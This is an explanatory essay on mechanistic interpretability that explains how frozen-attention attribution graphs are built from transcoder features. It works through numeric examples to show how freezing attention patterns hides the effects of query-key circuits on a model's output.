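# What frozen-attention attribution graphs fail to explain about model behavior

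## Attention heads, features and attribution graphs

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a language model computed one output on one prompt. Its nodes stand for the words of the prompt, the concepts active inside the model and the candidate next words, and each edge has a number showing how strongly one node raised or lowered another. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into parts that a person can follow. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) set out the standard version, developed at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried. Other groups have since rebuilt the tools. In a joint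 review by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues counted over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can generate one.

A frozen-attention attribution graph takes as given which earlier words the model attended to. It therefore traces the information that passed from one word to another, but does not show why the model attended to those words.

### The residual stream and the attention head

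The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and turn each token into a vector of numbers called its embedding. The model then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back in. After the last layer, another matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probabilities of the next token.

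*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers wrote. If a later layer reads this sum through a linear map, one can split what it reads into the share that each earlier contribution supplied.

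Each layer is either an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which works within a single position, or an attention layer, which moves information between positions. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel, and each head adds its own output to the stream.

An attention head computes queries and keys from the residual stream, which we write as $x_i$ at position $i$. The query at position $i$ is $q_i = W_Q x_i$, and the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$ is $k_j = W_K x_j$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are matrices. The attention score for a pair of positions is the dot product of the query and key, which most implementations also divide by a constant. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and divides each exponential by their sum, which gives positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one for each query position. These weights are the attention pattern.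 For example, if three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first score rises to 3, the weights become 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the second and third tokens lose weight even though their own scores did not change.

To move information between positions, the head computes a value $v_j = W_V x_j$ at each position $j$, averages these values using the attention pattern as weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

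Elhage and colleagues noticed that these four matrices only ever act in pairs. Substituting the definitions gives

$$\text{score}_{ij} = x_i^\top (W_Q^\top W_K)\, x_j, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, (W_O W_V)\, x_j .$$

An attention head's query and key matrices make up its QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. Its value and output matrices make up its OV circuit, which determines what information the head copies from the attended token and how it writes that information to its output. For a given attention weight, a token's effect on the head's output depends only on that token.

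Elhage and colleagues found an error in one-layer models that results from the separation of the QK and OV circuits. In these models, a head helps to complete both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its QK circuit makes "in" and "at" attend back to "keep", and its OV circuit makes an attended "keep" raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". The OV circuit has no access to which word is attending, so the head also promotes the incorrect phrases "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

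The split also makes possible a trick, which they present as a thought experiment. One runs the model once, recording every head's attention pattern, then runs it again with the recorded patterns in place of fresh ones. In a model built only from attention layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because the softmax was the only nonlinear step (they set aside normalization, which rescales the stream before each layer). Ameisen and colleagues build their graphs on this trick, but the MLP layers in a full-sized model are a second obstacle to linearity.

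### Features and transcoders

An MLP layer expands the vector at one position into a larger set of numbers, the activations of its neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and projects the result back to the width of the residual stream. Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

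Researchers therefore look for better units using a family of techniques called sparse dictionary learning. They train an auxiliary network to rewrite the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a very long list. Each entry is a direction in activation space, called a feature. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active and the output tokens it promotes. These labels can be wrong. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had mislabelled some features even in two-digit addition, where they could check a feature against every possible input. They had labelled one feature as representing any sum ending in 5, but it represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9.

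The first such networks to catch on, sparse autoencoders, reconstruct activations at a single place in the model. A transcoder imitates a computation: it takes in what the MLP layer takes in and predicts what the layer puts out. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this property to trace circuits through MLP layers. For an input vector $h$, a transcoder computes

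$$z = f(W_{enc}\, h + b_{enc}), \qquad \text{predicted output} = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec},$$

where $f$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero and the entries that survive are the active features. Training rewards accurate prediction and penalises activity, so that few features are active at once. The list is long: Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used transcoders with 163,840 features for each layer of the Qwen-3 models. The attraction for tracing is that a feature reads from the stream linearly and writes to it linearly, with the whole nonlinearity tucked into the step that sets its activation.

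Each feature in a cross-layer transcoder still reads the stream at one layer, but it contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues prefer this design because successive layers of a model often amplify the same signal. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain made up entirely of Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features of the first layer. In one comparison, the average path from prompt to output shrank from 3.7 steps to 2.3. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter chain may not match the steps the model actually takes.

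### Building a graph for one prompt

In the first worked example, an 18-layer research model receives the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the invented acronym with "DAG", a single token in its vocabulary. The aim is to explain how the model produced this completion.

One could study a "replacement model" in which the transcoder replaces all the MLP layers, but its behaviour drifts from the original's because small errors in one layer compound in the next. With the largest transcoder for this model, which has 10 million features, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the test prompts, a set that excluded easy cases.

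A local replacement model is built for a single prompt. It replaces the MLP layers with the transcoder and, at each layer and position, adds back the exact difference between the true MLP output and the transcoder's prediction on that prompt. It also freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on that prompt, so the only nonlinear step left is the threshold inside each feature. The local replacement model reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly on that prompt but may not do so on others, much as a Taylor approximation agrees with a function near one point and diverges further away.

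The graph has four types of node:

- token embeddings, one for each token of the prompt;
- active features, each at a particular layer and position, so that one feature active on two tokens makes two nodes;
- error nodes, which hold the differences added back above;
- output nodes, for the logits of likely next tokens.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones. They influence the rest of the graph, and nothing in the graph explains them.

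An edge is the direct linear effect of one node on another. It equals the source's activation times a weight that sums every route from source to target through the residual stream and the heads' OV circuits. A feature's incoming edges sum to its input before the threshold. A single backward pass from a target node through the frozen model, the same operation that computes gradients in training, gives the effects of all upstream nodes at once.

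The result is far too large to read. Around a hundred features are active at each token of the prompt, and even a short prompt can yield millions of edges. Pruning cuts this down by estimating how much each node matters to the output, counting indirect routes as well as direct ones. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that each node's incoming edges sum to one. Call the resulting matrix $A$. Its square holds the strength of all two-step paths, its cube that of all three-step paths, and so on, and the whole series has a closed form:

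$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I .$$

A node's influence is its total effect in $B$ on the output nodes, weighted by their probabilities. By default, pruning keeps the most influential nodes until they account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This leaves roughly 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

The choice of thresholds is subjective, and Ameisen and colleagues call their own arbitrary. For a similar acronym, the International Advanced Security Group, the default threshold left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87. Completeness measures how far the graph accounts for the inputs to its important nodes. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) caps the graph at the 4,096 most influential features and then keeps 80% of node influence and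 95% of edge influence.

Even after a graph is pruned, a person has to interpret it by grouping nodes with similar roles into supernodes. For instance, three features active on the token "Digital" respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but they go into one supernode because all that matters in this example is that the word begins with D.

### The acronym graph, and how to test it

Grouped in this way, the graph for "DAG" has three main paths, one from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promote features at the last position for outputting the word's first letter in the right place, labelled "say D_", "say _A" and so on. These promote a "say DAG" feature, which raises the token's logit. Each word also has a direct edge to that logit, which passes through attention heads but no other features. Two other groups of features represent that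 the text is inside an acronym and that the acronym has already begun with N. The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it contributed mainly through attention patterns.

All of this describes the local replacement model, so it remains a hypothesis about the original. To test it, Ameisen and colleagues intervened in the original model, setting the features of one supernode to the negative of their normal values and measuring the downstream effects. Suppressing the features for a word suppressed the matching initial, and "say DA_" fell when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicts. Some supernodes needed stronger interventions. Suppressing "say _A", which contains a single feature, had little effect on the output until they increased the strength fivefold.

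This is decent evidence, with two reservations. The direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the graph because both come from the same linear weights, so the real test is whether the graph predicts indirect effects further downstream. The researchers also held attention patterns fixed during the interventions, so the test, like the graph, could not detect effects that run through changes in those patterns.

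Activation patching is a related experiment that doesn't require features. A researcher runs the model on one prompt while replacing an internal activation with its value from a different prompt, and measures how the output changes. If the output shifts towards the answer for the second prompt, the activation carried information that the answer depends on.

Later work on attribution graphs has mostly kept the original method, including the frozen attention patterns. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to Gemma-3-4b-it, which takes images as well as text. Hanna and Ameisen used it to show that a Qwen-3 model about to write "an accountant" already has features for "accountant" active when it chooses "an" over "a". They note that the effects they compute are exact but exclude a feature's impact on the attention patterns.

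In the acronym graph, the edge from "Digital" to "say D_" connects two different token positions, so it must pass through attention heads. Its size reflects what those heads carried and how much of it arrived. The heads' QK circuits determine why they attended to "Digital", but Ameisen and colleagues state that their model "ignores the 'QK-circuits' but captures the 'OV-circuits'".

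## What a graph leaves out when attention is frozen

The formula for an edge shows exactly where the frozen attention weights enter a graph, and so what freezing them leaves out.

### The formula for an edge

Take a source feature $s$, active at token position $c_s$ and layer $\ell_s$, and a target feature $t$ at position $c_t$ and a later layer $\ell_t$. In the method of Ameisen and colleagues, the edge between them is

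$$E_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_{s,\ell}^{\top}\; J^{\blacktriangledown}_{(c_s,\ell)\to(c_t,\ell_t)}\; e_t .$$

The factors have the following meanings:

- $a_s$ is the source's activation on this prompt.
- $d_{s,\ell}$ is the source's decoder vector, the direction it adds to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ for each unit of activation. A feature of a cross-layer transcoder writes at several layers, hence the sum. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* uses a separate transcoder for each layer and needs only one term.
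- $e_t$ is the target's encoder vector, the direction in the stream that the target responds to.
- $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ is a Jacobian, a matrix of derivatives. It describes how a small change in the residual stream at the source's position and layer affects the stream at the target's.

The triangle stands for stop-gradients. A stop-gradient keeps a quantity's value but treats it as a constant in the backward pass, which computes the derivatives. Ameisen and colleagues apply stop-gradients to the MLP outputs, the normalization denominators and the attention patterns. This loses little for the MLP outputs, because the transcoder's features stand in for the MLP layers and have their own nodes, but nothing in the graph stands in for the attention patterns.

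With these quantities held constant, the Jacobian is a sum over paths from source to target. A step along the residual stream leaves the signal unchanged. A step through a head multiplies it by the head's OV matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions. If a single head carries the signal from $c_s$ to $c_t$, the path adds

$$a_s \, A_{c_t c_s} \; e_t^{\top} (W_O W_V)\, d_s$$

to the edge, where $d_s$ is everything the source has written by that layer, per unit of activation. A path through two heads with weights of 0.8 and 0.5 has a factor of 0.4.

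Attention weights therefore affect the size of every edge between different tokens. Two features can be equally active on two prompts but have a strong edge on the first and a weak edge on the second because the heads attended elsewhere there, and neither graph would show this cause.

### The two ways a head's output can change

Let $u_j = W_O W_V x_j$ be what a head would write if it gave all its attention to position $j$. The head's output at position $i$ is then $\sum_j A_{ij}\, u_j$, and in each term both the attention weight and the value depend on the residual stream. By the product rule, a small change in the stream changes the output by

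$$d\,\text{output}_i \;=\; \sum_j A_{ij}\, du_j \;+\; \sum_j dA_{ij}\, u_j .$$

The first sum measures the effect of changes in the information the head copies from each token, with its attention held fixed. The second measures the effect of attention shifting between tokens whose information stays the same. Freezing attention sets every $dA_{ij}$ to zero, which deletes the second sum. A large change, such as removing a feature, also produces a term in which attention weights and values change together, and freezing deletes that too.

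Elhage and colleagues similarly distinguish three ways an earlier head can affect a later one. In V-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's values. The two heads then act like a single head that moves information in two steps, and a frozen graph includes this as a path. In Q-composition and K-composition, the earlier head's output enters the later head's queries or keys and changes where the later head attends. A frozen graph omits both. In the small two-layer models that Elhage and colleagues studied, V-composition tended to matter little, while Q- and K-composition gave the second layer much more expressive attention patterns than the first. Freezing therefore keeps the less important kind of interaction, at least in those models.

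Researchers accept this loss because the second sum is hard to divide between features. A feature's effect on an attention weight depends on which other features are active at both positions, and on the scores of all the other tokens. When the pattern is fixed, each feature makes a definite contribution, and these contributions can be added together. Ameisen and colleagues describe freezing as a way to split the study of transformers into two steps, and their graphs cover only the first, which is explaining the model's behaviour given its attention patterns. The second step is explaining the patterns themselves.

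*DifFRACT* (2026) makes the same compromise outside language models. It traces circuits in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model, and treats attention weights as constants. The paper calls decomposing those weights into feature-level causes "a separate, harder problem".

A reader can't detect the omission from the graph itself. The incoming edges still sum exactly to the target's input, because the frozen attention weights are the ones the model used on that prompt. The omission doesn't show up in the error nodes either, so a graph could score well on completeness while leaving out the step that decided the answer.

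### How tokens compete for attention

The missing sum depends on how attention weights respond to scores. Write $S_j$ for the score of token $j$ and $A_j$ for its weight, for a fixed query position. The derivatives of the softmax are

$$\frac{\partial A_j}{\partial S_j} = A_j (1 - A_j), \qquad \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial S_j} = -A_k A_j \quad \text{for } k \neq j .$$

When one token's score rises, the other tokens lose attention weight in proportion to the weight they had. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 10 to every score leaves the pattern unchanged. A token with a score of 3 may therefore get nearly all of a head's attention on one prompt and hardly any on another.

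Whether a higher score helps the output depends on which tokens lose weight. Let $z$ be the logit of interest, and $g_k$ the amount by which it rises per unit of attention weight on token $k$. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, combine these derivatives into

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial S_j} = A_j \sum_{k \neq j} A_k\, (g_j - g_k).$$

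Raising a token's attention score raises the logit only if that token contributes more than the average of the tokens that lose weight to it. If all the attended tokens contribute equally, the derivative of the logit with respect to each score is zero, even if the model would fail without those tokens.

Edin and colleagues give an example with three tokens whose attention weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so the head's output is 1. If you remove the score of either the first or the second token, its weight moves to the other and the output is still 1. If you remove both scores, the weight moves to the third token and the output falls to 0. They call this effect attention self-repair, and report finding it across all the inputs and language models in their experiments. Because of it, testing one score at a time, whether by gradient or by removal, can make every score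 look unimportant.

### A worked example with two tokens

Suppose a head at the end of a prompt can attend to just two earlier tokens. One is "Sally", and full attention to it would add 4 to the logit for "Sally" as the next word. The other adds nothing to that logit. Their scores are 3 and 1, so the weight on "Sally" is

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^1} = 0.881,$$

and the head adds $0.881 \times 4 = 3.52$ to the logit.

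Suppose one feature on the "Sally" token, perhaps one for the names of aunts, supplies the whole score of 3 but contributes nothing to the value. The frozen graph gives this feature an edge of 0 to the logit, and the features that supply the value get all 3.52. Suppressing the feature while holding the attention pattern fixed would not move the logit, which would appear to confirm the graph.

In the real model, removing the feature lowers the score of "Sally" from 3 to 0, below the other token's score of 1. The weight on "Sally" falls to 0.269, and the head's contribution falls by 2.45 to 1.08, even though the feature has no credit in the graph.

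Removing the stop-gradient from the attention pattern accounts for only about half of the true drop in this example. The derivative of the logit with respect to the score is $0.881 \times 0.119 \times 4 = 0.42$, and multiplying it by the 3 points that the feature supplies gives an estimate of 1.26. This linear estimate is too low because it uses the slope at the current score, and the slope gets steeper as the two scores approach a tie.

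The estimate gets much worse if the feature supplies a score of 8 instead of 3:

| | "Sally" scores 3 | "Sally" scores 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight on "Sally" | 0.881 | 0.999 |
| Contribution to the logit | 3.52 | 4.00 |
| Feature's credit in the frozen graph | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient estimate with attention unfrozen | 1.26 | 0.03 |
| True drop when the feature is removed | 2.45 | 2.92 |

The feature now matters more than before, but the gradient estimate has almost vanished because the attention weight has saturated. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) point out in *AtP* that if only one key varies, its attention weight follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. A head that attends very firmly to one token is on the upper flat part, where the slope gives almost no information about what would happen if the token lost much of its score.

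Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the results of activation patching without running every experiment. They compared the estimates with the true effects on a pair of prompts in Pythia-12B, an open language model. The method gave low ranks to many components that mattered, especially queries and keys. Patching many of these changed the attention weights considerably, which fits the saturation explanation. The gradient can be corrected, but a plain backward pass through the softmax does not reliably fill in the missing term.

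A similar problem occurs at the lower end of the curve. Suppose a token's attention score is 7 points below that of the only other token, so its weight is 0.0009. Closing the gap would raise the weight to 0.5, but extrapolating from the slope at the starting point gives only about 0.007. Very small weights are common. In the pretraining of a language model with 2.2 billion parameters, *LASER* (2024) found that about 80% of attention weights were below 0.001 and about 20% were below one ten-millionth. Some of this is inevitable, since the average weight over 2,000 tokens is 0.0005. Because weights are so often this small, a gradient will usually give almost no credit to a feature that keeps a token from being attended to, even if the token would receive most of the attention without that feature.

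Even a perfect measurement of the key feature's effect would not fit into the original graph. In the first version of the example, removing the value features lowers the logit by 3.52, and removing the key feature lowers it by 2.45. These effects add up to 5.97, although the head contributed only 3.52. They overlap because the head's contribution depends on both. Adding an edge of 2.45 for the key feature would mean that the edges no longer sum to the logit they are meant to explain.

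### Writing a score as a sum of feature pairs

A more tractable approach is to stop before the softmax and explain the score. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with a method called QK attribution. They train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at each layer, which allows them to write the stream at position $i$ as

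$$x_i = \hat{x}_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \hat{x}_i = \sum_f a_{f,i}\, v_f + b .$$

Here $a_{f,i}$ is the activation of feature $f$ at position $i$, $v_f$ is the feature's direction, $b$ is a constant bias vector, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Write $W_{QK}$ for $W_Q^\top W_K$. Substituting both positions into the formula for the score and multiplying out gives

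$$
\begin{aligned}
S_{ij} = x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j
 &= \sum_{f}\sum_{g} a_{f,i}\, a_{g,j}\; v_f^\top W_{QK}\, v_g && \text{(feature pairs)}\\
 &\quad + \sum_f a_{f,i}\, v_f^\top W_{QK}\, b + \sum_g a_{g,j}\, b^\top W_{QK}\, v_g + b^\top W_{QK}\, b && \text{(bias terms)}\\
 &\quad + \varepsilon_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j + \hat{x}_i^\top W_{QK}\, \varepsilon_j && \text{(error terms)}
\end{aligned}
$$

Each term in the first line is the amount that one feature at the query position and one at the key position together add to the score or subtract from it. The sum is exact for the simple attention layer described here. If the model normalizes the stream first, the feature vectors must go through a linearized version of that step. Rotary position encoding makes the matrix depend on the distance between the tokens.

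The bias terms describe preferences that do not depend on a particular pair of features. For example, Kamath and colleagues found heads in which the query-side bias interacted with name features on the key side, which suggests these heads tend to attend to names in general. The error terms correspond to error nodes, and if they are large, most of the score remains unexplained.

In the two-token example, the score of 3 might consist of 2 points from a feature pair and 1 from the query-side bias. The pair would join the aunt feature on "Sally" to a feature on the last token, such as one that is active when an aunt's name should come next. Removing the last-token feature would lower the score for "Sally" to 1, equal to the other token's, and the head's contribution would fall from 3.52 to 2. The frozen graph would leave out this effect too.

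Because the terms are products, a pair's contribution can't be divided uniquely between its two features. Gradients can also count the same influence twice. Edin and colleagues give an example in which one upstream signal produces both a query of 12 and a key of 15, for a score of 180. Removing the signal lowers the score by 180. The gradient estimate is 360, because it adds the effect through the query, with the key held constant, to the effect through the key, with the query held constant.

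The number of feature pairs is a practical difficulty. With a hundred active features at each position, a single attention score has 10,000 pairs, and every head has its own score for every pair of positions. Kamath and colleagues rank the feature pairs by the size of their contribution to the score and read the largest.

Ge and colleagues had already published a method for multiplying features through the QK circuit in 2024. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) used it in a graph of a two-layer transformer completing a repeated sequence. That model was too limited to show more interesting behaviours.

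### The three missing pieces

For an edge between two tokens, a frozen graph does not show:

- why a head attended to the source token, meaning which features at the two positions produced its score;
- which heads carried the edge;
- why the other tokens lost, meaning what kept their scores too low to take the attention away.

QK attribution explains only where a score came from, and to use it you must already know which head's score to examine. The graph does not identify the head because each edge is a sum over all paths from source to target. If one head contributes 3 to an edge and another contributes −2, the graph shows an edge of 1. Summing loses this information, so the problem would remain even if the attention patterns needed no explanation.

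Separating the heads again takes a lot of computation when the two features are several layers apart. With 12 heads per layer, there are 13 routes through each layer, counting the residual stream. Over three layers that makes 2,197 possible paths, before counting the intermediate tokens. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by placing features at every layer, so no edge passes through more than one head in succession. They then record each head's share.

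*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares ordinary GPT-2 with a sparse version, trained further so that each head attends to few tokens. Over ten pruned attribution graphs, the sparse version needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions, to account for 90% of the attribution carried by attention. Ten graphs from one small model are limited evidence, but they suggest that an edge in an ordinary model may combine contributions from many heads and pairs of positions.

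Even a full breakdown of the score for the token that gets the most attention does not explain why it gets the most. In the earlier example, "Sally" has a score of 3. Suppose a feature lowers the other token's score from 5 to 1. Without that feature, the weight on "Sally" would be 0.119, and the head would add only 0.48 to the logit instead of 3.52. The feature is active on a token that contributes nothing to the answer, so it has no edge to the logit in the frozen graph. It is also absent from the breakdown of the score for "Sally", which is 3 with or without the feature. It appears only as a negative term in the breakdown of the other token's score.

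Kamath and colleagues can compute these negative terms because their method decomposes the score at every position. They do not yet have an automatic way to identify which ones decided the competition, so a researcher has to find them by hand.

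## When the choice of token is the decisive step

Frozen-attention graphs leave out how tokens compete for attention, which matters more for some behaviours than others. On some prompts, the heads attend to an obvious token, and the main thing to explain is how the model then uses the information. But when the model's answer is simply whatever the heads retrieve, the graph omits the step that determines the answer.

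### The condition

The choice of token determines the output when the model could produce either of two outputs by applying the same copying operation to different positions. For example, a model that answers a multiple-choice question with "B" could have answered "C" by copying the letter from another line. A model that completes "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary" could have written "John" by copying the other name.

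For a single head, let $g_j(y)$ be the amount that the head adds to the logit of output $y$ per unit of attention weight on token $j$. The head then contributes

$$\Delta = \sum_j A_j\,\big[g_j(y) - g_j(y')\big]$$

to the gap between outputs $y$ and $y'$. The condition holds if moving the attention weights to another token in the prompt, with every $g_j$ left alone, would reverse the gap. Suppose full attention to the token "B" adds 4 to the logit for "B" and nothing to the logit for "C", and the reverse is true of the token "C". Attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give a gap of 3.2 in favour of "B". If the weights change places, the gap is 3.2 in favour of "C", although neither token's information has changed.

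Whether the choice of token is decisive depends on which two outputs are being compared. The choice may determine whether the model answers "B" or "C" but have little to do with why it answers with a letter at all, which a frozen graph may explain well.

Attention can also matter when the choice of token is not the decisive step. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a French sentence asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (large). When Kamath and colleagues inhibited features for "opposite" on the query side, the model began to predict synonyms of "petit" instead. Synonyms and antonyms both start from the same word, so the inhibition probably changed which heads attend to "petit", and a frozen-attention graph also omits how those heads are selected.

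### Incomplete graphs and misleading graphs

Some graphs fail because transcoders reconstruct the MLP outputs imperfectly, which has nothing to do with attention. For their largest transcoders, Ameisen and colleagues report normalized errors of about 11.5% on the 18-layer research model and 21.7% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They could often find an interesting mechanism despite the resulting error nodes. But when they gave Haiku a malware request disguised with scrambled letters, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and they could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

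Unlike the gap left by frozen attention, this kind of incompleteness is visible and should shrink with better transcoders. Both problems can occur in a single prompt. Kamath and colleagues explained the attention in a multiple-choice question, but error nodes hid how the model had worked out which option was correct.

A graph can also mislead because a feature's frozen effect and its full effect can have opposite signs. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens. At full attention, one would add 4 to the correct logit and the other would add nothing. A feature on the useful token supplies 1 of those 4 points but lowers the token's attention score from 3 to 1, which ties it with the other token. Each token then gets half the attention, so the feature's frozen effect is +0.5. Without the feature, the head would add about 2.6 to the logit instead of 2, so the feature's full effect is about −0.6.

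With the feature active, the head splits its attention evenly and contributes 2 to the logit. The frozen graph gives the feature a positive edge of 0.5. Without the feature, the useful token's weight would rise to 0.881 and the head would contribute $0.881 \times 3 = 2.64$. So the feature lowers the correct logit by 0.64, and suppressing it would strengthen the correct answer, even though the positive edge suggests the opposite.

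How often this happens in real models is unclear. Lindsey and colleagues warn that mechanisms missing from a graph may overwhelm the direct effects it predicts, but they don't say how often. The broadest check by Ameisen and colleagues can't settle the question either. On 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graph had assigned. The rank correlation was fairly good, at 0.72, but they compared absolute values because their measure of influence has no sign. An effect of the right size in the wrong direction would therefore have counted as agreement.

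### The argument, premise by premise

The case against using frozen graphs for these behaviours is short:

1. The edges of a frozen graph hold the attention pattern constant.
2. For some behaviours, only the attention pattern separates the right output from the wrong ones.
3. An explanation of why a model gave one output rather than another must identify what separates them.
4. So, for these behaviours, the graph does not explain the output.

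The claim about edges follows from how the graphs are built, and it still describes current practice. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026), a study of simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, builds its graphs with the open-source Circuit-Tracer library and treats attention as a constant. Comparing the graphs of two prompts doesn't remove this limitation, because each graph is built with its own prompt's attention pattern held fixed.

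Changing how heads choose tokens, without editing what they copy, gives the best evidence on whether the attention pattern alone can determine if a model answers correctly. Kamath and colleagues did this on a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". They removed one kind of feature from the "Sally" token, but only inside the QK circuits of selected heads. Haiku then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.

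"Only" is probably too strong for most real prompts, since the values at the right and wrong tokens are likely to differ in some way that also affects the output. But if the attention pattern accounts for most of the difference between the answers, the graph still leaves out most of what separated them.

A critic is more likely to reject the claim about explanation, because people often explain an event by listing its causes, without comparing it to anything. A graph by Ameisen and colleagues shows why the comparison matters. The research model completes "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". Features for "plays" and "sport" raise the logits of basketball, football and other sports. Features for Michael Jordan lead to basketball features, which raise basketball and lower football. All of these are causes of the output, but only the route from Michael Jordan explains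 why the model didn't answer "football".

It is fair to expect a graph to show what separates two outputs, because some graphs do. In their joint review, Lindsey and colleagues write that attribution graphs explain why a model behaved one way but not why it didn't behave differently. That seems slightly too pessimistic about the basketball graph, where features separate the answers, but it is about right for cases where attention separates them.

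### Objections

A true account of what the model copied explains something about its output, even without a comparison. An edge from the "Sally" token to the "Sally" logit is evidence that the name came from the prompt and not just from the model's general knowledge of aunts' names. So Ameisen and colleagues are arguably too harsh when they call such graphs "essentially useless".

The same account would fit a wrong answer equally well. In the example with "B" and "C", the frozen graph has edges of 3.6 from "B" and 0.4 from "C" to their respective logits. If the model had wrongly chosen "C", the two numbers would have been swapped, and you would conclude that it answered "C" because it copied "C". The graph doesn't explain why the model chose the token it copied, whether the answer is right or wrong.

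The features that steer attention may appear in the graph anyway, because a head copies them along with the rest of the token's information or because they raise the logit through the residual stream. A researcher who notices such a feature could guess that it also steers attention, and then test the guess. This is useful, but it depends on luck, because the feature's edges measure only its other roles, and pruning can discard it however strongly it affects attention. If it survives pruning, its edge may have the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

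Ameisen and colleagues also say that they concentrated on case studies where attention was not the "crux" of the computation. If they are right about those cases, this argument does not undermine their main findings, including the basketball graph. But because they selected cases this way, their successes are limited evidence about other prompts. They mention many cases where freezing attention ruined the graph, and they suspect that similar circuits operate on a wide variety of prompts.

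Someone making a graph for a new prompt can't rely on that selection. A rough check is to read the prompt and see whether the competing answer was available at another position.

### Two-hop recall: Dallas, Texas, Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or through a memorised direct association between the two cities.

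The graph by Lindsey and colleagues contains both a two-step route and a shortcut. In the two-step route, features for "Dallas" promote features for "Texas", which promote features for saying "Austin". Features for "capital" promote features for saying a capital, which also feed into saying "Austin". The shortcut consists of direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin".

Whether the model answers "Austin" or "Sacramento" depends on which state it has represented, and the graph has nodes for that. The prompt contains no token for Sacramento or California, so changing where the model attends could hardly produce "Sacramento". Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found using a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

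The results of other interventions also matched the graph. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the features for saying a capital largely unaffected, while suppressing "capital" did the reverse. In this case the graph identified an intermediate step that nobody could have identified from the prompt or the answer. According to the joint review, researchers have since found the same step in the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, again alongside shortcuts.

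*MicroLens* (2026) supports the two-step account with a different method. It studies Gemma-3-4B-it, an open model with 34 layers, using "lenses" that translate the residual stream at a given layer into words. On 25 prompts about US cities, one lens showed the state before the capital 92% of the time. Many of the model's errors also look like two-step reasoning that stopped halfway. For example, it answered "Florida" when asked for the capital of the state containing Tampa.

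*MicroLens* also shows why the position of an intermediate step matters. Swapping in another state at the city's token made the model name that state's capital, if the swap came early enough. By about layer 25, the last token had copied the state from the city's token. Swapping the state at the last token then left the answer as "Austin", even though a lens could still read the state there. To show that the model uses "Texas" at a given position, one therefore has to check that changing it there changes the answer, not just find it there.

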